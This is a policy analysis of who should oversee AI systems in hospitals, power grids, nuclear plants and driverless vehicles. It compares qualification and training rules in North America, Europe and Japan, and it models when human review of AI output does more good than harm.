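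Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors might rely on AI while it is part of their routine and recover when it is gone. The Polish situation is more relevant to monitoring, because a monitor works with the AI every day and must perform well when it suddenly fails. A monitor would also have less warning than the Polish doctors, who could see whether the AI was on.

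Training with AI does not necessarily harm beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

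### When does human review do more good than harm?

Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can also introduce errors when monitors intervene. If the AI is usually right, a monitor has many more opportunities to spoil a correct output than to fix a wrong one.

Suppose that a monitor reviews 500 outputs in a shift, and that 0.2% of them, or one output, is wrong. She detects 70% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. A hit is an error that she catches, a miss is an error that she lets through, and a false alarm is a correct output that she overrides. In an average shift, the results are:

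| | AI is wrong (1 output) | AI is right (499 outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor overrides | 0.7 hits | 10 false alarms |
| Monitor accepts | 0.3 misses | 489 correct acceptances |

She would therefore make about 14 needless overrides for each error she caught. Her review would do more good than harm only if a missed error were more than about 14 times as harmful as a needless override, and the threshold is higher once her salary is included.

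The general rule is that review pays if

*p* × *h* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *N*

where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* is the share of errors that the monitor catches, *f* is the share of correct outputs that she overrides, *M* is the cost of a missed error and *N* is the cost of a needless override.

Head CT scans easily exceed a ratio of 14, because a needless second look takes a few minutes while a missed bleed can kill the patient. That ratio is harder to exceed when the override is drastic, such as disconnecting a transformer that supplies thousands of homes.

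The result depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. The threshold would fall from 14 to 1.4 if 2% of outputs were wrong, and rise to about 143 if only 0.02% were. Human review worked so well in the knee experiment partly because the software was wrong 9% of the time. If a hospital had been using the software's answers without review, adding clinicians' review would have corrected roughly ten errors for every correct diagnosis it made wrong.

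The monitor's hit rate will also probably fall below 70% if errors become rarer. If it fell to 45%, about what the very experienced mammography readers managed, the threshold would rise from 14 to 22. A company can't measure the hit rate well from ordinary work, because at one error per shift it would take months to collect a reasonable sample, and some missed errors would never be found. It would have to plant errors, ideally in a simulator, since Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer deliberately made to fail more often.

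A monitor can do more good by overriding less often. If she stepped in only when she was fairly sure, she might catch 50% of errors and override 0.5% of correct outputs. She would miss more errors, but the threshold would drop to 5. The better policy depends on how much harm missed errors do compared with false alarms. If a missed error would be catastrophic, the company should accept many false alarms to catch the extra 20% of errors.

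The software can also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. In the knee experiment, hiding the software's answer on 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented an estimated 42% of the cases in which it misled clinicians, and lost only an estimated 3% of the cases in which it corrected them. The cut-off was chosen and tested on the same data, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding poor predictions helped when people were better than the AI, but that showing all of them was preferable when the AI was better, as is increasingly the case in hospitals.

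### Checking the overrides

The calculation changes a great deal if a second person can check each override before it takes effect. She would look at about 11 cases per shift instead of 500. Suppose she approves 90% of the justified overrides and rejects 90% of the needless ones. Together, the two would then catch 0.63 errors per shift and make one needless override, so review would do more good than harm if a missed error were more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a needless override.

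Breast screening already uses a related arrangement. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested how AI affected Swedish radiologists, who read mammograms in pairs and held consensus discussions.

A second check can't recover errors that the first monitor missed. It also gives the second person a tedious job, since only about one in 15 of the overrides she sees is justified. If she gets used to siding with the AI, she will reject the few justified ones too. To avoid this, she needs to look at independent evidence, such as the scan or a separate sensor, before she sees what the AI and her colleague concluded.

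Checking also takes time. A hospital can usually hold a non-urgent report for ten minutes, but a person monitoring a car that is about to hit someone has no time to get a second opinion. In less urgent cases than that, the monitor can sometimes take a low-risk, reversible step first, such as pausing an automatic switching sequence while the grid is stable, and ask a colleague before doing anything drastic. A false alarm then does less harm, so she can act on weaker suspicions.

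## Who should monitor AI in power grids and power stations?

Certified operators are the natural choice to monitor AI in a grid control room in real time, because they know the grid and can act at once. In North America, they must already pass an examination, and their employers must check that they can perform new tasks. The engineers who keep the control-room software working are nearly as important, but the same rules mostly do not cover them.

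### What AI does on the grid

Grid operators have to match generation to demand second by second and keep the load on every line within safe limits. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists only two machine-learning tools that the Texas grid operator, which manages about 1,250 generating units, was using in August 2025. One forecasts how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The other flags unusual spikes in market prices and unusual price gaps between locations. Both tools are only advisory.

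PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states, was similarly cautious after its own trials. According to *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI has enormous potential, but PJM does not expect to realise it quickly. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, ran a working group on AI in network operation from 2022 to 2024, partly because operators face too much data and a growing mental load. A tool that needs constant checking would add to that load.

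Contingency analysis is a more demanding use of AI. Every few minutes, conventional software simulates the loss of each important line or generator and lists the losses that would overload other equipment. A grid with 5,000 such components has about 12.5 million possible pairs of losses, too many to simulate in full. An AI model can pick out the pairs most likely to cause trouble, and the conventional software can then simulate only those.

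The operator gets a reliable calculation for every pair on the list, but learns nothing about dangerous pairs that the model left out. To find those, someone has to simulate a random sample of the rejected pairs. If a sample of 10,000 contained no dangerous pair, the true share would probably be below 3 in 10,000, but the whole grid could still have more than 3,000 dangerous pairs. The sampling therefore has to continue for months and concentrate on the most worrying parts of the network, which nobody can do while running a shift.

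Language models have entered control rooms more slowly. NREL, a US national laboratory, has developed eGridGPT, a language model meant to help operators choose a response. It tests its suggestions on a simulated copy of the grid before presenting them, and the operator decides. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a language-model tool that reads and summarises reports of planned outages. ERCOT sees such models as promising in a supporting role with expert oversight, but lists weaknesses including little training data from the power industry, poor grounding in physics and missing safety guardrails. Newer models are much better at engineering calculations, but without guardrails they can still recommend actions that the operating company would never allow.

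Power grids have long used software that acts by itself. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds. These systems follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance. Machine learning has a greater role in large batteries, where trading software such as Tesla's Autobidder decides when to charge and sell.

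The tools differ in how easily a person on shift can check them:

| Tool | Advises or acts | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demand or wind forecast | Advises | A second forecast; actual demand a few hours later |
| Contingency screening | Advises, but determines which risks the operator sees | Full simulation of a sample of rejected cases |
| Outage or procedure assistant | Advises | The original report or procedure |
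| Battery trading software | Acts | Charge readings; fixed limits on power |

### How North American operators qualify

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding in the United States. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) requires three kinds of organization to staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate: transmission operators, which run the lines; balancing authorities, which match generation with demand; and reliability coordinators, which oversee a wide area.

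Operators earn the certificate by passing an examination. Those who work at a reliability coordinator must show competence in eight areas, including voltage, protection and emergency operations. None of these areas covers software or data, although an examiner could ask about a failed monitoring tool under "system operations". An operator can therefore be certified without having judged an AI system's output. Under the programme's long-standing terms, the certificate lasts three years, and holders renew it with 140 to 200 hours of continuing education, depending on the type of certificate. They can spend some of those hours on AI if a suitable course exists, but PER-003-2 does not require this.

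Someone without a certificate may perform an operator's reliability tasks only if a certified operator at the same desk directly supervises them and keeps ultimate responsibility. A data scientist could sit in the control room and warn that a forecast looks wrong, but could not take over the operator's work. The rule covers "personnel", so it leaves open what happens when software performs the task.

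In a November 2024 white paper, NERC said that the operator should have the final say on actions generated by AI. This is the right default, but it can easily become a formality, as when an operator has thirty seconds to approve a switching plan and no other calculation to compare it with.

### Where AI fits into the required training

An exam for a whole continent can't cover one utility's new software, so NERC leaves that to employers. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, or PER-005-2, requires each company to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability and to review the list every calendar year. The company must base its training on the list and verify at least once that each operator can perform her assigned tasks. If it adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that the operators assigned to that task can do it.

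Suppose a utility buys software that recommends which lines to switch to relieve an overload. It could add "accept or reject a recommended switching plan" to its list. NERC's guidance asks for performance standards that someone can observe or measure, such as how quickly or accurately a person must work. The utility could therefore require an operator to notice within five minutes that a plan is based on the wrong position of a circuit breaker, and then to relieve the overload without the software. A supervisor could test this on a simulator in an afternoon.

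A less careful utility could comply with PER-005-2 without doing any of this. Companies use their own documented method to decide what counts as a task, so a utility might conclude that the task is still "relieve an overload" and that the software doesn't change it. Even if the utility does add a task, its operators could work with the software for nearly six months before anyone tests them. A supplier's update could also introduce new kinds of errors without changing the task, and then the six-month period for testing would never start.

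The simulator requirement also has gaps. It covers emergency operations and applies only to companies whose facilities have certain critical limits, or that have protection systems or operating guides to deal with breaches of those limits. NERC does not require any simulated emergency to include a failure of the company's AI tools.

Auditors would also find it hard to tell good testing from bad. They accept supervisors' check sheets as evidence, and the severity of a violation depends on what share of the staff the company has verified. A company that tests 65% of its operators with a demanding simulator exercise is in severe violation, while one that only fills in a check sheet for every operator may be in full compliance. NERC could fix much of this within the existing standard by requiring companies to verify operators before they use a new AI tool, and again after an update that changes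 how the tool behaves.

The rules are weaker still for companies that run power stations or batteries. PER-003-2 does not apply to them, so their dispatchers need no NERC certificate. PER-005-2 requires training for dispatchers at a central office if they may develop instructions for the plants under their control, but exempts those who "relay dispatch instructions without making any modifications". If AI software wrote the instructions and a dispatcher only passed them on, the company could argue that she needed no training. Exempting her would make little sense, because she might be the only person who sees a wrong instruction before it reaches the plant.

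PER-006-1 offers a better precedent. Since April 2021, it has required staff who control a power station in real time to be trained in how protection systems and remedial action schemes work and how these can affect their plant. A remedial action scheme automatically takes a drastic step, such as disconnecting generators, when a particular fault threatens the grid. Both act too fast for staff to supervise, but staff can understand what has happened and avoid making it worse. People who work alongside fast AI controls need the same kind of knowledge. However, NERC does not require the training to be specific to the plant, and generic training would be less useful for AI systems, because their behaviour depends on the data they learned from.

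### The engineers behind the screens

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, is a good example of why software engineers should help monitor AI. That afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without any warning on the operators' screens. The servers that ran it then failed. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic alerts and restarted the servers, but this did not fix the alarms, and the staff did not check with the control room whether the alarms were working.

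The operators took the silence to mean that all was well. Other companies phoned to report trouble on FirstEnergy's lines, but for more than an hour the operators trusted their own displays over the callers. Meanwhile, an analyst at the regional reliability coordinator had switched off the automatic runs of the state estimator, the program that works out the condition of the whole grid from thousands of measurements. He fixed the problem he was working on but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on.

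None of this software used AI, but AI can fail just as quietly. At FirstEnergy, the computer staff knew that the servers had failed and the operators were hearing about failing lines, but neither group connected the two problems. Giving the operator the final say would not have helped, but requiring the computer staff to call the control room might have.

According to FERC, the official investigators urged NERC to require training for operators, IT support staff and their supervisors to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". In 2007 FERC directed NERC to consider the staff who keep the state estimator, contingency analysis and alarm software available, supplied with current data and producing usable results. The people who maintain AI tools would do much the same job.

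NERC's 2009 proposal dealt with only part of FERC's directives, according to a later FERC order. PER-005-2 eventually required training for "operations support personnel" on how their work affects the operators' tasks. NERC limits this group to people who coordinate or assess outages for the current or next day, or who calculate the grid's operating limits. More than twenty years after the blackout, the requirement covers an engineer who uses an AI tool to plan tomorrow's outages, but generally not the engineer who keeps that tool running.

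Companies can change this without waiting for NERC. They can put these engineers through the same simulator exercises as the operators, using a failed data feed or a frozen forecast as the scenario, and check whether anyone calls about the problem.

### Europe relies on the employer

The EU's System Operation Guideline, a binding 2017 regulation, also requires certification for the people who run transmission grids in real time, but each grid company sets the criteria and trains, assesses and certifies its own staff. A certificate can last up to five years before the company has to extend it.

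A company that buys a new forecasting tool can therefore add it to its certification at once, whereas a common examination changes slowly. But the same company chooses the software, decides how much its operators need to know about it and judges whether they know it. NERC's system has the same weakness for company-specific tasks, but an outside body tests the basics.

### How nuclear plants license their operators

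Nuclear plants combine an outside examination with testing on the actual equipment. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior reactor operators, who can also direct others at the controls. Each licence covers only a particular plant or specified units. Candidates take a written examination, answer questions and demonstrate tasks around the plant, and respond to faults on a simulator of its control room while examiners watch.

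A licence lasts six years, but its holder has to keep proving herself in the meantime. Requalification includes an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination at least every two years. An operator who has not worked enough shifts in a quarter has to work under supervision before returning to normal duty. (A 2025 executive order told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, so some of these details may be changing.)

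The NRC's operator licensing office also audits selected examinations, trains the examiners every two years and handles informal appeals, according to *Operator Licensing Program Office Update* (Anderson, 2026). Nobody does this for a supervisor with a check sheet at a utility.

| | North American grid operator | EU transmission operator | US reactor operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests basic competence | NERC | Employer | NRC |
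| Who tests work with local equipment | Employer | Employer | NRC at first, then mostly the employer under NRC rules |
| How long the credential lasts | Three years | Up to five years | Six years |
| Regular retesting | None required for unchanged tasks | Depends on the employer | Yearly operating test, written examination every two years |

The simulator tests are especially useful for AI because they can show directly how well a crew catches its errors, at least when the crew's members know they are being tested. The tests routinely include failed instruments, so examiners already see whether a crew notices that one reading contradicts the others. A plant that introduced an AI adviser could make it fail in the simulator too, for instance by letting it recommend an action based on a stuck sensor.

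American nuclear plants have so far kept AI away from the controls. Staff at Diablo Canyon in California, for example, have a language-model tool that searches the plant's technical documents. Federal rules allow only licensed operators, or trainees under their direction, to manipulate a reactor's controls. Other equipment that can affect the reactor's power may be used only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Automatic safety systems can shut the reactor down by themselves, but a learning system that continually adjusted the reactor's power would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

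The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI sorts applications by autonomy, from software that informs human decisions to software that decides without human involvement. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly advised developers to consider both how autonomous an AI system is and how much harm its failure could do. Neither the plan nor the joint advice creates an AI qualification for reactor operators.

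### The shift technical advisor

Nuclear regulators have tried adding an expert to the control room before. During the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel made it look as if the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before a newly arrived supervisor had a backup valve closed. By then the water had fallen below the top of the core, and much of the fuel melted over the next hour or two.

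The operators were licensed and had plenty of readings, but they lacked someone who understood the physics well enough to see that the readings did not fit together and who had no other job at that moment. The NRC therefore began requiring a shift technical advisor at every operating plant in 1980. Advisors needed a degree in engineering or science, or an equivalent education, and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. They advised the shift supervisor instead of working the controls, and did not need an operator's licence. They could be elsewhere on the site if they could reach the control room within ten minutes.

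The NRC intended to reconsider the advisor position once operators had better training and control rooms had better displays. In a 1985 policy statement, it allowed plants to keep a separate advisor or give the role to a senior reactor operator with the right education. It preferred the combined role. In 2021, it accepted a plan from NuScale, a developer of small reactors, for a control room without a separate advisor. NuScale had first tested crews on a simulator.

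It is hard to tell how much the advisors helped. Serious accidents at American reactors have been too rare since 1979 for accident numbers to show much, and plants improved their training, procedures and instruments in the same years. The supervisor who spotted the open valve at Three Mile Island is some evidence that it helps to have someone come to a problem fresh, but he was experienced in operations rather than an academic engineer.

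The equivalent for a grid control room would be an AI expert on every shift, which would be expensive. A week has 168 hours, so filling one position takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and five or six once holidays and training are included. On most nights these experts would have very little to do. Bainbridge's warning about people who watch for rare failures would apply to them even more than to operators, because operators also have a grid to run.

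Most AI failures on the grid don't require an expert on shift overnight. If a forecast has been getting slowly worse, the analysis can wait until morning. If it suddenly becomes absurd, the operator can switch to a backup forecast without knowing why the model failed. An expert on shift would be valuable mainly when a company can't easily do without the AI, or when a major disturbance makes it unclear which of several AI tools still work. An ice storm, for example, could create grid conditions that were missing from every model's training data.

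The nuclear advisor is also a slightly different kind of expert than the comparison suggests, because the NRC added someone who could reason about the reactor rather than a specialist in control-panel electronics to interpret the misleading light. The closest equivalent on the grid is a power engineer who can work out from line flows and voltages whether an AI recommendation makes physical sense. In the knee-scan experiment, too, skill at the task itself was the best protection against wrong advice.

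A utility could start with a software engineer on call and one certified operator per shift who has extra training in the company's AI tools. This resembles the combined role that the NRC came to prefer. In an emergency, however, that operator may be too busy running the grid to question the software, so the utility should decide beforehand who takes over her desk when the others need her advice. A separate advisor would become worthwhile if utilities let AI control equipment that has no good manual fallback.

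### Operator, engineer or data scientist?

Real-time oversight should stay with the certified operator, who can compare an AI system's output with the rest of the grid and is already responsible under PER-003-2 for what happens at her desk. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation by the laboratory formerly called NREL, lists "deference to expertise" among the habits of reliable organisations. In a control room, that should include listening to a software engineer who reports that a model is receiving old data, even if the operator's screen looks fine.

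Engineers who maintain the control software should monitor the AI tool itself in real time. They can see whether data arrive on time, whether a model has stopped updating and whether a recent software update changed its settings. They often can't judge whether a switching plan is wise. They should be able to take a faulty tool out of service, but only after telling the operator, who may be relying on it.

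Data scientists contribute most to systemic oversight. In grid forecasting, they can check every forecast against actual demand within hours, which is rarely possible with predictions in hospitals. Suppose that a grid with a demand of 50 GW keeps 3 GW of generation in reserve, and that its forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 GW. Demand would exceed the forecast by more than the reserve in about 12 hours a year. If drift raised the standard deviation to 1.5 GW, this would happen in about 200 hours a year.

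An operator might barely notice that typical errors had grown by half a gigawatt, because large errors would still be uncommon in any one week, but a data scientist would easily see the change in a month or two of records. Real forecast errors include more extreme values than in this example, and several bad hours can come in a row. This makes the risk harder to calculate but does not weaken the case for keeping the records.

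The data scientist may still misread the cause. If forecasts are too low every hot evening, she might retrain the model, while an engineer who knows the network would recall that a large data centre connected in June and is missing from the inputs. The two should review the errors with an operator who can tell them which ones caused trouble in the control room. The engineer should lead because he is already responsible for the tool and can change or withdraw it.

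None of the three should make the final judgment on compliance. The company's compliance staff can collect the evidence, and auditors from NERC or its regional bodies can check it. For AI tools, the auditors should ask for training records and a list of simulator trials, with the number of planted errors that the operators caught. They would learn far more from the trial results than from signed training records.

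## Who should supervise driverless vehicles?

Driverless vehicles have no licensed driver, so lawmakers have had to decide who should take over the driver's responsibility. The job is best divided between two people. One should answer the vehicle's requests for guidance, and needs to know the local traffic rules and pass a test on the kinds of requests it sends. The other, an engineer or technician, should decide whether a vehicle with a possible fault may keep driving. Germany's rules come closest to this division, while California's are strictest about people who steer.

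### What each supervisor can make the vehicle do

Companies use job titles inconsistently, so it is safer to classify supervisors by their power over the vehicle. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines test drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants. German law includes the role of technical supervisor.

| Role | Location | What the person can make the vehicle do | If the person does nothing |
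|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver | Driver's seat | Anything a driver can, immediately | The software drives on, even if it is wrong |
| Remote driver | Elsewhere | Steer, brake, accelerate and change gear | Nobody is driving, so the vehicle has to stop itself |
| Remote assistant | Elsewhere | Take advice, accept a new goal or come to a safe stop | The vehicle waits or decides for itself |
| Technical supervisor | Usually elsewhere | Carry out a manoeuvre that needs approval, or stop driving itself | The vehicle does not carry out the manoeuvre |

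The test driver has the most control over the vehicle but also the dullest job, as the fatal crash in Tempe showed. Remote assistants have an easier task in one respect, because the vehicle sends them a question when they need to pay attention.

Some people hold more than one of these roles. Tesla's remote staff, for example, both advise the software and drive. In California, even assistants who only give advice must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. This power is useful, but stopping in a live traffic lane can cause a crash, so assistants need to know when not to use it.

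### Germany requires an engineer or technician

Germany sets out the supervisor's qualifications in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the transport ministry's ordinance on driverless vehicles, or AFGBV for short. Under section 14, a technical supervisor must have:

- a degree in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, or a state technician's diploma in one of these fields
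- training from the manufacturer on the particular vehicle
- a valid driving licence for that class of vehicle
- proof of reliability, consisting of a certificate of good conduct and extracts from the official registers of licences and traffic offences.

More than three penalty points disqualify a candidate. The technician's diploma is a vocational qualification that people usually earn after an apprenticeship and some years of work, so candidates do not need a university degree. Computer science is not on the list, so a programmer who wrote part of the driving software could not supervise the vehicle without one of the listed qualifications.

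The supervisor can use helpers if the vehicle's owner agrees. Helpers need at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, but no degree or diploma. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year on how to handle the vehicle and on any major changes to it or its software. Each course ends with a practical test in which they deal with simulated faults. Helpers need a driving licence for the vehicle's class only if they drive it manually or approve manoeuvres.

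The yearly test is arguably the best part of the rule, because it checks what people can do with the current version of the vehicle. But the section does not clearly require the supervisor to repeat her own training, so an engineer who took the manufacturer's course in 2023 could be responsible for helpers who know the 2026 software better than she does.

Section 14 also applies when a vehicle has put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", for example by stopping at the roadside with its hazard lights on. Before the vehicle can continue, the supervisor must find out what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If a defect caused the stop, she must drive the vehicle manually until the defect is fixed. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the company must remove it at once, and she investigates afterwards using the recorded data.

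Public authorities check these qualifications by reviewing documents. A company that wants to run driverless vehicles in an area must submit the supervisor's records with its application and report any staff changes without delay. The authority must withdraw its approval if the company no longer meets the staffing requirements. This gives the state much of the control that a licence would, but without a state examination. The manufacturer teaches the course and decides who passes, even though it also wants to sell vehicles to companies that need qualified staff.

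Maintenance is a separate job, and the people in charge of it need a master craftsman's certificate in vehicle mechanics, or an engineering or technician's qualification with at least three years' work in the field. Every day before service, they must test-drive the vehicle and then check its brakes, steering, sensors and other systems. They also carry out a full inspection every 90 days. A supervisor can therefore concentrate on faults that appear on the road.

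### Is the German rule too strict?

German transport companies and manufacturers have criticised the requirement for a technical qualification as excessive. Engineers and technicians are scarce and expensive, and many of the problems vehicles encounter have little to do with engineering. Bus companies already employ control-room staff who guide drivers around roadworks and broken-down lorries, but however well these staff know the city, they cannot become technical supervisors without a listed degree or diploma.

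Allowing helpers addresses much of this criticism. An experienced bus controller can take the manufacturer's course and approve manoeuvres under an engineer's responsibility, so the company doesn't need an engineer at every desk. Section 14 sets no limit on how many helpers or vehicles one supervisor may have. That keeps costs down, but a company could also make one engineer responsible for hundreds of vehicles and have that engineer rarely look at any of them.

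The case for requiring an engineer or technician is strongest when a vehicle has stopped because of a possible fault. Suppose a sensor cuts out for two seconds and then works normally. A bus controller who sees a clear road and no current fault may let the vehicle continue. An engineer is more likely to suspect a loose connection, which could fail again at the next bump. She may also recognise that other vehicles of the same type have the same weakness.

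An engineering degree is much less useful for deciding whether a police officer is waving a car through a junction. In the knee-scan experiment, the clinicians most skilled at the exact task were the hardest to mislead, which suggests that experienced drivers and controllers are better suited to traffic questions. Nobody appears to have compared engineers with experienced drivers in this work, so this argument is based on what the tasks involve rather than on accident figures.

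A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial. The remote driver counts as the vehicle's driver and needs a driving licence and special training, but no engineering qualification. A driving test measures much of what a remote driver does, but it does not teach anyone to diagnose faults in driving software, so it makes sense to require more formal education of a person who approves a vehicle's manoeuvres.

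### California is stricter with drivers than with assistants

California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They treat a remote driver much like a test driver in the vehicle, but ask far less of a remote assistant:

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
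|---|---|---|
| Permit from the DMV | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the vehicle and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no blame for a crash that injured or killed someone, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training and certification by the company | For each driving task | For each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must assess and reduce the risk | No requirement |

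Remote drivers of heavy lorries must also meet federal standards for commercial drivers, keep to limits on working hours and take drug and alcohol tests. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the rules for both groups from vehicle testing to commercial services.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department originally wanted assistants to have permits too, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Permits were meant to let the department monitor driving records, and assistants do not drive. The department also considered individual permits an unnecessary burden because assistants may change jobs frequently.

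The first reason shows only that a driving record is the wrong thing to check, since someone with two speeding tickets may be excellent at recognising a closed lane on a screen. The department could still have required an outside test of how well assistants answer questions. High turnover makes such a test more valuable, because a company that often replaces its assistants always has many beginners on duty.

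California's best requirement for assistants is that a company may assign a request only to someone it has trained and certified for that type of request. For example, a company could certify a new assistant to deal with double-parked vans but not school buses. But the rules don't define the types, so another company could put vans, buses and flooded roads into one category and give everyone the same short test. The DMV receives an outline of the course but doesn't set the pass mark.

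Remote staff must also deal with emergency services. Under the new rules, companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and must direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Staff who talk to first responders need to speak clearly and have a good understanding of what the vehicle can do, but a driving test doesn't assess either skill.

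### Britain and Japan regulate the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts most of the responsibility on companies. When no one on board can take over the driving, a licensed operating company must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act does not require the staff who do this to hold a degree or pass an examination, though ministers can add detail through regulations. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

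An approach like this suits companies whose vehicles need different kinds of help, because each can design its own jobs. But it works only if the regulator looks closely at how staff perform. A company can easily show that it employs enough people and has good manuals, even if those people often give wrong answers.

Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. A company needs permission from the regional (prefectural) public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who can be in the vehicle or watch remotely. The supervisor does not need a driving licence because they do not drive, but after a crash they must call the emergency services and have someone sent to the scene. The company is responsible for training.

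Japan thus requires neither of the two qualifications that Germany considers essential. This was fairly safe for its first such service, in the town of Eiheiji, where small vehicles followed a former railway line at up to 12 km/h. It would be harder to defend for a taxi fleet in central Tokyo, where a supervisor may have to interpret hand signals, temporary signs and other drivers' behaviour.

### What seven American companies disclosed

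In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

Because of this refusal, outsiders cannot judge how much a given error rate matters. Suppose that assistants give one wrong answer in a thousand. If each of 3,000 cars requests help twice a day, the fleet receives six wrong answers a day, but if each requests it ten times a day, the fleet receives 30. Regulators would also need to know how many of those answers could endanger someone, since some, such as a wrong answer about a parked van, may only cause a delay.

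Six of the companies use only assistants based in the United States, nearly all of whom have a US driving licence. Motional exempts a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Waymo, by contrast, has about half of its assistants in the Philippines and the other half in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Those in the Philippines need a local licence but not a US one.

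Waymo defends this arrangement by pointing out that assistants only advise the software. It says its vetting includes checks of criminal and driving records, drug tests and training in American road rules. Its US-based response team handles collisions, contact with police and towing.

Markey's office is right that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of American traffic law. Many countries, for example, have no rule that oncoming traffic must stop for a school bus. Waymo can teach this rule in a few minutes, but nobody outside the company checks whether its assistants have learned it. Even California's new rules require only that assistants hold a "valid" licence and that companies record where it was issued, so they seem to allow foreign ones. A written test on the traffic rules of each state where an assistant's cars operate would address the problem more directly than a ban on foreign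 staff, and would also identify assistants in Michigan who don't know Texas law.

The companies' figures for one-way delay between vehicle and assistant also varied:

| Company | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
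| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the vehicle, 80 to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no comparable limit for remote assistance. The delays for Waymo's two groups differ by only a tenth of a second, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 1.1 metres. That could matter to someone steering, but it matters much less to someone answering a question sent by a stopped car, because looking at the scene and replying probably takes several seconds.

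Tesla's failure to disclose its delays is more worrying than Waymo's extra tenth of a second, because Tesla's staff can drive its cars remotely and a long delay could directly cause a collision. Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving helps, since a car at that speed moves only about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, but regulators would still need to know Tesla's longest delays to judge whether the limit is low enough.

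### The wrong answer in Austin

The school-bus incident in Austin is a good test of these rules because a remote assistant's answer led directly to the violation. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane to pick up pupils at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning. The road had two through lanes in each direction and a turning lane, but no central barrier. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

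Three other vehicles then overtook the bus on its own side of the road. Another passed it in the lane to the right of the Waymo car before the assistant gave the wrong answer. When the Waymo car drove on, the vehicle behind followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally.

The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented this error. The NTSB has not said whether the assistant had a US licence, but a licence would not have guaranteed the right decision. The other five vehicles presumably had licensed drivers, who were at the scene and still passed the bus. An engineering degree would have been even less relevant, since the assistant did not need to diagnose a fault in the car or its software.

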